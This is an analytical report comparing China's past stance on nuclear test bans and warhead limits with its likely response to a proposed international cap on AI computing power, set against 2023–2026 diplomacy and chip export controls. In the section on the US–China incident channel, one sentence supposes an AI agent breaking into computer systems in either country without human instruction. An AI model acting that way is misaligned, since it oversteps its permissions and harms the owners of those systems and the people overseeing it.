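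Foreign pressure had less effect on the schedule. Japan suspended its grant aid after China's test of May 1995, and China tested again that August. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the test site, lodged formal protests. China still carried out six tests in 25 months, about twice its average pace. Some analysts believed that it had cancelled another test in autumn 1995 to avoid losing more Japanese aid. If so, the pressure had a small effect. Gill and Medeiros infer that the leadership had decided in principle by 1993 or earlier to sign the treaty, perhaps expecting that China could keep testing until it took effect.

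The two explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. Having enough tests explains why China could accept the treaty, but not why it wanted to sign. Its designers would still have learned something from another test, and China could have continued testing outside the treaty. Concern for its standing explains why it chose to sign. The effort to catch up explains well why China ran its tests so quickly before stopping, which concern for its standing does not explain.

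The summary of Zou's report from CISAC lists China's long-standing support for abolishing nuclear weapons as a major reason for supporting an early treaty. But Beijing had used the same goal to reject a test ban in 1963. China's stated reason for signing therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right, and it is a poor guide to whether China will accept a treaty.

Other governments could still use that principle against China. *Coercive Engagement*, a chapter on American policy towards China, argues that the United States prevailed in 1996 through "rhetorical entrapment", by appealing to commitments Beijing had already made rather than by using material threats or payments. But Japan did put some material pressure on China by cutting aid. China's 1982 offer to join nuclear reductions is also a counterexample to entrapment. The American and Russian arsenals have since shrunk by more than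 half, but nobody has managed to hold China to even a modified version of that offer.

There is less evidence that Chinese leaders had changed their minds about arms control. Gill and Medeiros found that the leaders justified signing the test ban treaty by national interest and did not adopt the view that states gain security through mutual restraint. The Foreign Ministry's separate arms control department cannot have caused the signing, because it was created only afterwards, in 1997. Individual experts may have changed their views earlier. A Chinese officer who worked on the negotiations wrote in 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development", but the officer could have expected a ban without supporting one.

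In 2025 Wu was still urging China to stop seeing arms control mainly as a way to restrain it and to recognise a shared interest in preventing nuclear war, which is further evidence that China's thinking had not changed deeply. He says that unofficial dialogues since the mid-1980s trained young scholars and helped create China's arms control community. This probably made China a more capable negotiator. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its support for one type of dialogue because official talks had made no progress. If such contact does change minds, the United States gave up some of its chance to influence China's thinking.

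### What France and China had in common

Comparing China with France helps show which parts of the record are unique to China. Like China, France refused to join the PTBT and stayed outside the NPT until 1992. Both countries tested during the CTBT talks and signed the treaty when it opened. But China took no break from testing comparable to France's moratorium, which, according to Gill and Medeiros, lasted nearly four years before France carried out its last six tests between September 1995 and January 1996.

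France, a democratic American ally, did some of the same things as China, so communist ideology and hostility to Washington cannot explain what the two had in common. Starting late is a better explanation. But France carried out more than four times as many tests as China before stopping, so late starters do not seem to stop at a particular number or ratio. Both countries stopped after a series of tests that helped them complete weapons they planned to keep, which supports the idea that a latecomer wants enough for its own plans.

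Each country's choices affected the other, which weakens the comparison. France's decision to join the NPT pressured China to follow, and French testing in 1995 meant China did not face the criticism alone.

France and China also differed in ways that a late start cannot explain. France promised to observe the NPT long before joining it, while China condemned the treaty. France has ratified the CTBT and declared an end to producing fissile material for weapons, and China has done neither. France could rely on American protection if its own force proved too weak, and it had less reason to fear what American intelligence might find. China's suspicion of inspections and its reluctance to give up options therefore probably come more from its rivalry with the United States than from its late start.

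Like China, Britain has no treaty limit on its warheads, even though it started its nuclear programme earlier. A country with a few hundred warheads may want the United States and Russia to cut first, whether it started early or late. So China's refusal to accept a ceiling when it had about 300 warheads is weaker evidence that it was acting as a latecomer than its refusal to sign a test ban before its first test.

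### Treaties on other weapons

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and, according to the 1995 white paper, had reported to the United Nations under it every year since 1987. It was among the first signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention and ratified it in 1997. Gill and Medeiros count the chemical treaty as the second multilateral agreement, after the CTBT, in which China accepted a verifiable limit on its own weapons.

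Both conventions ban a whole class of weapons for everyone, so neither preserves a leader's advantage in numbers. China's acceptance fits the catching-up explanation, but China also had simpler reasons to accept. In 1995 it said that it neither produced nor possessed chemical weapons, and the chemical convention obliged Japan to destroy the large quantities its troops had abandoned in China during the war. In return, China accepted on-site inspections, which it was resisting in the test-ban talks. China therefore does not object to foreign inspectors in every case, and its objection may be strongest where they could learn about the weapons it relies on most.

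The 1997 landmine ban (the Ottawa Treaty) is harder to explain. China refused to sign, although the ban applied equally to every country and would not have locked China into an inferior position. Many governments supported the treaty, so concern for its image should also have led China to sign, though refusing was less embarrassing because the United States and Russia stayed out too. Olson (2012), reviewing *Social States* in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that Johnston himself mentions this refusal as a case that may count against his theory.

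China had already joined a convention that restricts the use of landmines without abolishing them. It probably stayed out of the full ban because mines are a cheap way to defend long land borders. Any state might act on the same self-interest when a treaty would take away a weapon it still wants.

Self-interest of this kind could also explain much of the nuclear record without reference to China's late start. But a rule that China joins treaties requiring little sacrifice and refuses those requiring a lot doesn't fit two important decisions. China refused the NPT in 1968, although joining would have required little sacrifice, and signed the CTBT in 1996, although that required a lot. The catching-up explanation fails to fit only the NPT decision, provided that catching up means wanting enough weapons rather than equality.

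On balance, China's need for a force it sees as sufficient is the best single explanation of which nuclear limits it will consider. Once it has that force, its international standing and the risk of isolation help determine whether it signs. Principle mostly affects how China argues its case, while learning mostly affects how well it negotiates.

### How far seven decisions can settle the question

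Seven decisions by one country are too few for a statistical test, and each affected the next. For example, China joined the NPT in 1992. Three years later, the nuclear powers won the treaty's permanent extension largely by promising serious disarmament efforts, including a test ban. China's membership therefore made it more awkward to refuse the test ban in 1996.

China cooperated more in the 1990s, but its test data, wealth, membership of institutions and contact with foreign experts were changing at the same time, so it is unclear from that decade which mattered most. China's decisions in 1968, in 1996 and on the landmine ban are more useful because the explanations predict different decisions in these cases, though none of them fits all three.

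The sources are uneven. Historians can read American records of what Kennedy wanted in 1963 but have much less access to Chinese leaders' discussions. Olson points out that Johnston relied largely on anonymous interviews from 1996 to 2001, and that secrecy makes such research difficult. Medeiros criticizes earlier scholars for basing their general explanations mainly on China's decision to join the NPT, which is weak evidence about its other commitments.

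Much of this research also covers the 1980s and 1990s, when China was joining treaties quickly. China has since built up its arsenal and refused talks on numbers, although evidence from those decades alone might have suggested that it would accept further limits as its officials gained experience. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), China's latest white paper focuses mainly on making deterrence between China and the United States more equal, and less on arms control. This favours the catching-up explanation for the recent period, but it cannot show whether China would sign a numerical limit once it thought it had enough weapons, because China has not yet faced that choice.

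## 2023–2026: what China has said and done about limits on AI

As far as is publicly known, no government has formally asked China to accept a cap on AI computing power, so Beijing has not had to accept or refuse one. Outsiders have to infer its likely answer from what it has written about AI rules in general and from its reaction to existing US limits on its access to AI chips.

### Equal rights to develop AI

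Xi announced China's main proposal for governing AI in October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. China sent it to the UN secretary-general a few days later, in a letter the United Nations published as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The proposal, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), says that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but the United States had by then been restricting sales of advanced chips to China for a year.

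China's claim that countries have equal rights to develop AI goes further than its 1995 demand for an equal say in arms control, because it covers the technology itself. In 1995 China supported the NPT, which denies nuclear weapons to most countries, but it now argues that nobody should keep a country from developing AI.

The initiative leaves room for restrictions. China wanted AI that "always remains under human control", systems managed according to their level of risk, and technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. It also wanted "equal rules for all countries". But a country could follow such rules without limiting how many chips it has.

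China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued that July, is milder. It includes a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" but does not mention monopolies or coercion, perhaps because China wanted a text that many foreign delegations could support. The plan favours expanding computing power rather than limiting it. It proposes building data centres and "intelligent computing power" faster, helping poorer countries to develop AI, and creating a "unified computing power standard system". A common unit would make it easier to measure each country's computing power, but the plan presents the standard as part of building compatible infrastructure.

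At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. It will be based in Shanghai, according to the city government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its founders include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. At a press conference on 17 July, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China would work with others to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He also listed Xi's promises to developing countries, which include 5,000 training places over five years.

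None of this would limit anyone's computing power. A Chinese government plan published the next day, 17 July, aims to improve access to it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The new organisation does give China an early part in writing AI rules, which it did not have with the PTBT or the NPT. But those rules will have little effect on the most advanced systems unless the United States follows them too.

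Xi told the 2026 conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned of "new historical injustices", DW reported. He also repeated China's objection to "overstretching" national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). The principle of open access suits a country whose companies cannot buy the best chips, but those companies have also acted on it to some extent by releasing powerful models that anyone can download.

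### The gap in computing power and the chip controls

No estimate of the gap in AI computing power is as widely accepted as SIPRI's warhead counts. Anyone counting would have to combine chips of very different speeds and decide whether a chip that a Chinese company rents abroad belongs in China's total or the host country's.

On 20 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was building its own chips and was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had a policy to defend, and a gap in chip technology is different from a gap in the number of chips installed.

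The gap in AI models looks smaller. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes Chinese models as often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese models handled about half of its traffic in the first week of September 2026, the nineteenth week in a row that they handled more than American models. Those figures measure popularity on one service, where low prices help, and are little evidence of who has more chips.

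The US government broadcaster VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation.

An American export rule of January 2025 came closer than any other government measure to a numerical limit on other countries' computing power. It capped the number of AI chips that most countries could buy, exempted America's closest allies and kept the existing block on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries", according to Global Times. Washington had not offered China a quota in return for anything, so his reply shows only how China reacts to an imposed limit. The Trump administration later dropped the rule.

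Washington now licenses the sale of some chips to China. The best chip Chinese companies may buy is Nvidia's H200, which The Straits Times describes as second-tier. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai calls this policy "selective, conditional approval". It argues that Washington wants to keep the Chinese market without giving China a stable supply of computing power that could narrow the gap.

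Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips. If the Fudan analysis represents official thinking, China also has a reason to avoid relying on a supplier that could stop selling, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology in 1959. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, told the Associated Press that China and the United States each want to prevent the other from gaining a "tech chokepoint" over them.

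On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries and increases scrutiny of chip exports to several of those countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese companies had been able to get round the ban on buying the best chips by renting computing power abroad.

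### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to slow the improvement of their most advanced systems so that safety research could keep up. The heads of several rival companies supported a slower pace. Amodei wrote that controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

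According to OhmyNews, he argued that the United States could slow down only by as much as it was ahead of China. He also wanted Washington to ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop chip smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. The slowdown might have narrowed the American lead, but these restrictions were meant to protect it, so China would have been cooperating on safety with a country trying to keep China behind.

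At the Foreign Ministry's press conference on 14 September, a reporter asked Guo about the essay, citing both the calls for a slowdown and the claim that a Chinese lead threatened American security. According to Xinhua, Guo replied that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should work to make it open and inclusive. He said that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI.

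Guo did not say whether China would slow down or whether it thought anyone should. The next day, according to OhmyNews, he added that no single country or company could produce an effective solution and that the problem required true multilateralism. Global Times more bluntly called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China.

OhmyNews concludes that China objects to an American company setting a limit on how fast AI develops, not to the limit itself. This is possible, but Guo's silence is weak evidence for it, because the question let him answer the accusation against China without addressing the harder issue of whether to slow down.

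China's Commerce Ministry had sent a similarly mixed message a few days earlier. American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, or training new models on their outputs. The ministry called the charge groundless and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". In the same statement, it threatened countermeasures and offered constructive talks on AI on the basis of equality.

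### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (CISS, Tsinghua University, 2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue's purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

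The White House did not define an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country without human instruction. He said that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other.

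On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether this narrow arrangement meant that China was moving away from its long-standing support for broad rules agreed by many countries. Guo said that the United Nations should remain the main channel but that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly, according to China Review News. He called such talks part of a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

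On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods could make each country's models safer without slowing either country down.

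After the Shenzhen summit, which produced the declaration on nuclear risks, Bessent told the American channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, saying that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human involved. Under the narrower wording, a commander could order an attack and then let AI choose the targets.

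According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Even a precise text would be as hard to verify as a no-first-use pledge. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations if there are no clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans.

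The Trump administration has also publicly opposed the kind of international control that a compute cap would require. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump told Fox News in November that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but he has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. In Congress, the Democrat Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development, but her party does not control the administration, which would have to propose a pause to China.

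### Comparisons with nuclear weapons

Berkowitz reports that some observers have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. China has accepted this channel with the United States while refusing to commit to giving notice of missile launches. An AI accident could harm both countries, and reporting one might reveal little about China's nuclear forces. China may also have found the channel easy to accept because nobody has yet settled what must be reported.

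Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan mentions nuclear weapons. Chinese experts have also discussed AI in terms of cooperation and access to technology. For example, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, told a summit in Paris that "some major countries" were trying to shut down collaborative platforms just when humanity most needed to cooperate (*Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*). OhmyNews, a South Korean rather than Chinese publication, ends by remarking that the AI race resembles the conflicts between states when they were developing nuclear weapons.

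Some Chinese researchers see AI as a threat to China's missiles, though they do not necessarily treat nuclear treaties as a model for AI. If the threat is real, a limit that also held back American military AI could protect China's ability to retaliate. Beijing would then have a reason to consider such a limit even while it was behind in AI.

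## What the nuclear record predicts about a cap on computing power

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used to train a single AI system or on the total a country holds. Developers measure training in operations, the additions and multiplications that chips carry out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or four trillion trillion.

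The existing designs come from researchers and campaigners, and they would affect a latecomer in very different ways.

### Published designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an early draft treaty that borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set limit, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which sets the highest limit, would also cap the speed of a running system at 10²⁰ operations a second.

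Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the lowest limit. The institute regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. They would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

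The plan also bans research into better training methods, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds a year. If that continued for three years, a system trained at the limit could match one that takes 27 times as many operations today. The United States and China would be the first two members of the governing council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead.

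*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" with nearly the opposite purpose. Its main aim is to limit the ability of adversaries, "in particular China's", to buy or build the best data-centre chips. Members would export large quantities of these chips only to states that inspectors had found compliant with safeguards. China could in theory qualify, but the stated aim makes that unlikely. The NPT, by contrast, gave China the privileged status of a nuclear-weapon state.

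A third approach limits what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from a group of forecasters, recommends a deal between the United States and China that it calls Plan A. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, each country would move nearly all its chips into data centres that the other's auditors could inspect. The two countries would then set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, note that each country would still regulate its own companies.

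### A leader with 100 units and a rival with 10

Suppose the leading country has 100 units of computing power and its rival has 10. The table shows what four simple rules would do.

| Rule | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze at present holdings | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 for as long as the freeze lasts |
| One ceiling of 100 | 100 | 10, free to reach 100 | 10 to 1, falling to nothing if the rival builds up |
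| One ceiling of 20 | 20, after giving up 80 | 10, free to reach 20 | 2 to 1, falling to nothing if the rival builds up |
| No training run larger than 5 units | 100, enough for 20 runs at once | 10, enough for two runs at once | 10 to 1 in total, but none in the largest run |

The real gap may be wider. Koopmanschap and Barten, using counts from the research group Epoch AI, attribute about one in eighteen of the world's frontier AI chips to China (1.12 million of 20.2 million), though many chips have no known owner.

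The freeze raises the same objection as in the nuclear case, because it holds the rival at a tenth of the leader's level however much it could otherwise build. A ceiling of 100 removes that objection only if the rival can obtain more chips. If its own factories add one unit a year, it will need 90 years to reach the ceiling if export controls block all imports, but only six if it can also import 14 units a year. A common ceiling that left American export controls in place could therefore work like a freeze. A high warhead ceiling would not have this problem, since China makes its own warheads.

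A ceiling of 20 would suit the rival, but the leader would have to give up four-fifths of its computing power. Washington would probably refuse, as Fu Cong expected it to when he invited it to cut its arsenal to the size of China's.

Most published proposals are closest to the limit on training runs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China has much less total computing power than the United States but can concentrate enough of it on a few important projects to train competitive models. If the limit were low enough for Chinese developers to reach, they could match the largest American training run. American companies could still train more models at once and serve more users.

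Chinese developers might even do better than their rivals under such a limit, because a shortage of chips has already forced them to get more from each one, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes. But the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would stop them from improving their methods further. The plan also restricts new training but lets people keep using existing AI, so a country that had already trained stronger systems would keep that advantage, much as the United States kept the data from its nuclear tests. China would keep some strong systems too, including DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as much computing power to train as the proposed limit allows.

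### China would call a freeze a monopoly

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, asks whether the lessons of nuclear arms control apply to AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, one speaker hopes that they will. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, base their warnings on German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. The five predictions below are inferences from China's own nuclear record and assume that the United States formally proposes a cap by 2030. The percentages are rough judgements.

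If Washington proposed a freeze at present holdings, Beijing would almost certainly (about 95 per cent) denounce it as an attempt to preserve a monopoly. It made that charge against the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and in September 2026 its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking an AI monopoly. Beijing could also quote an American report, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, which uses "freeze-in-place" for a possible policy of tightening chip controls and confining China's technology companies to their home market.

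This prediction would be wrong if China accepted a freeze for more than a year without any promise that it could catch up. But a denunciation alone would be weak evidence of China's motives, since Beijing also denounced the NPT, which would have constrained it little. China's response to a high common ceiling, with chip sales allowed, would be better evidence. If it denounced that proposal in the same terms, its wish to catch up would not be enough to explain the objection.

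### It would answer with a broader proposal

China has often responded to a limited proposal with a larger one. It answered the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty with a plan to abolish nuclear weapons, and in 2026 it answered American calls for three-way talks by proposing a no-first-use treaty. It would probably (about 80 per cent) respond to a cap on computing power by asking for equal rules for all countries, a central role for the United Nations and an end to chip export controls. This prediction would be wrong if China only proposed a different level for the cap.

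The demand about chips would be easier for the United States to meet than the 1963 demands. Washington was never likely to close all its foreign bases, but it could relax export controls without weakening its existing forces, and it already licenses some sales. China would probably be bargaining seriously if it concentrated on chips, but if it also insisted on sweeping changes that Washington had already rejected, it might be more interested in blaming the United States for the failure of the talks.

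### It would join talks and safety channels first

China has already begun to do this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes their statement as brief and non-binding. The AI dialogue and incident channel followed in 2026. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times.

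The nuclear record would have suggested a slower start, because China joined the work of the Conference on Disarmament only in 1980, sixteen years after its first nuclear test. Such measures will probably (about 85 per cent) continue to come before any numerical limit, because they leave China free to build. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that a conversation about risks was the "low-hanging fruit". The prediction would be wrong if the two governments signed a binding cap before agreeing on which AI incidents to report.

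It is much less certain that the incident channel would survive a serious dispute over Taiwan. The nuclear talks did not survive one in 2024, and the channel has perhaps an even chance. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

### It would fight over inspection and foreign intelligence

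Inspectors cannot enforce a compute cap unless they know where the chips are. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt threshold from one study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed every smaller one. A site with 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units would look like ordinary air conditioning.

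A lower cap would force its enforcers to rely more on informants, sales records and visits. Scher and colleagues also propose using intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. In the CTBT talks, China resisted the use of foreign intelligence and made inspections harder to start. It would probably (about 85 per cent) make similar demands about data centres, particularly military ones. This prediction would be wrong if China readily let foreign inspectors into its data centres on the basis of American intelligence.

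An article in War on the Rocks describes hardware that could use cryptography to confirm how chips had been used without revealing details of the training. This might ease the dispute, but China would have reason to distrust the hardware if an American company designed it. The article also considers a more modest bargain, in which the two countries accept limited monitoring to get early warning of each other's advances without capping them. China would probably find this easier to accept than a cap, although monitoring can still expose secrets.

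### It would accept a cap after securing its own chips

China signed the CTBT eight weeks after finishing its last series of tests. For AI, the equivalent of finishing those tests would probably be securing a domestic supply of advanced chips. Beijing seems to want such a supply, since it has held back from buying the American chips on offer. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China accepts a lag in computing power for about ten years while it learns to make competitive chips. If this is right, China might be ready for a shared cap in the mid-2030s.

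This prediction is circular unless "enough" is defined in advance. A reasonable definition is that Chinese developers can train systems close to the world's best using only chips made in China. There is about a 45 per cent chance that China would accept a common ceiling within five years of reaching that point, if the United States offered one. If China still refused after five years, that would refute the prediction. If it accepted a ceiling while it still needed foreign chips, that would show that a domestic supply was not the condition for accepting one.

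Confidence in this prediction is low because the CTBT is the only clear precedent, and China has never accepted a cap on warheads. A rush to buy chips and start large training runs during the negotiations would be an early sign that China was repeating the pattern of its hurried nuclear testing in the 1990s.

### Where the comparison breaks down

China started late in nuclear weapons, but it is a close second in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A freeze on AI capabilities would preserve a much smaller gap than the nuclear treaties did, so Beijing might tolerate it. But a country only slightly behind may also reject a freeze because it thinks it can win. The nuclear record does not show which effect would be stronger, because China was never that close to the leaders in nuclear weapons.

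Export controls are another difference between the two cases. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019 and of AI chips from 2022, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington research centre. These controls already limit China without its agreement, so it might sign a cap in return for better access to chips. The nearest nuclear precedent is China's 1984 promise on exports, which failed to bring it the American reactors it wanted, so this time Beijing might want the chips before it commits to a cap.

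The controls also give China a reason to distrust a cap. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", which means controlling AI through computing power. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a cap would make those controls permanent.

A third difference is that a cap could bind the leader first. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war unless American development slows, and the two countries agree on monitoring, mostly of the United States. In that case China would be the one demanding a cap and strict inspections, contrary to the fourth prediction. But a high ceiling on warheads would also bind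 the United States and Russia first, and China has still refused to discuss one, so an agreement that mainly limits others may not be enough to persuade China to negotiate.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. China took almost 24 years to join the NPT, but an AI agreement could become unworkable in less than two. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In the main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes cooperation unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they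 illustrate the problem rather than forecast when a real agreement would fail. But they suggest the fifth prediction could come true too late to matter.

Computing power has far more civilian uses than nuclear explosions do. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. In 1996 China had a weak economic case for exempting peaceful nuclear explosions, but it would have a strong one for exempting computing power used in hospitals, factories and scientific research. Many developing countries would probably agree. These civilian uses make a broad counterproposal more likely, and make a limit on large training runs easier to accept than one on a country's total computing power.

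Inspectors could enforce a limit on computing power more easily than a ban on military AI, because chips are easier to track than models. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and that only three make the fast memory that goes with them. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons do not suit AI at all, because the same system can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They are right that inspectors could not tell what a model was for by counting chips, which is why a ban on military AI would be harder to enforce.

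### Whether China would gain from a cap

Some people who disagree about AI treaties agree that a cap could favour China. *Introducing Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, says China might agree to the plan because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Dodge and Hochberg also think China wants AI arms control because it is behind, but they expect China to cheat while American law makes American companies comply.

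China's nuclear record only partly supports the warning about cheating. The sale of magnets to Pakistan supports it, but outsiders have not confirmed the alleged test of 2020. The argument about falling behind is stronger, and it can apply even to a freeze. If a leader starts with 100 units of computing power and doubles them every year, while its rival starts with 10 and adds half each year, then after two years the leader has 400 units and the rival has 22.5. The leader's advantage has grown from 10 to 1 to almost 18 to 1. A freeze at the start would have kept it at 10 to 1, which is unfair to the rival but better than losing ground.

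If the growth rates were reversed, the leader's advantage would fall to less than 6 to 1, and the rival would do better by waiting. China is in this position with warheads, because its arsenal is growing faster than the American one. With chips, it may be falling further behind. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate that the computing power of Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The estimate comes from a paper in which Anthropic urges Washington to protect the American lead, and it leaves out the foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent. If Chinese leaders also expected to fall further behind, they would have a reason to accept a cap long before China could make enough chips itself.

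American officials have not tested this. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal research group that wants the administration to raise the subject with Beijing.

An equal ceiling on computing power would best answer China's old complaint, but it would also be the hardest for Washington to accept. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because the rival can no longer learn from the leader's new discoveries. A rival with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States would therefore have reason to demand much stricter inspections in return for an equal ceiling, and inspections were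 among the terms that China resisted longest in the test-ban talks.
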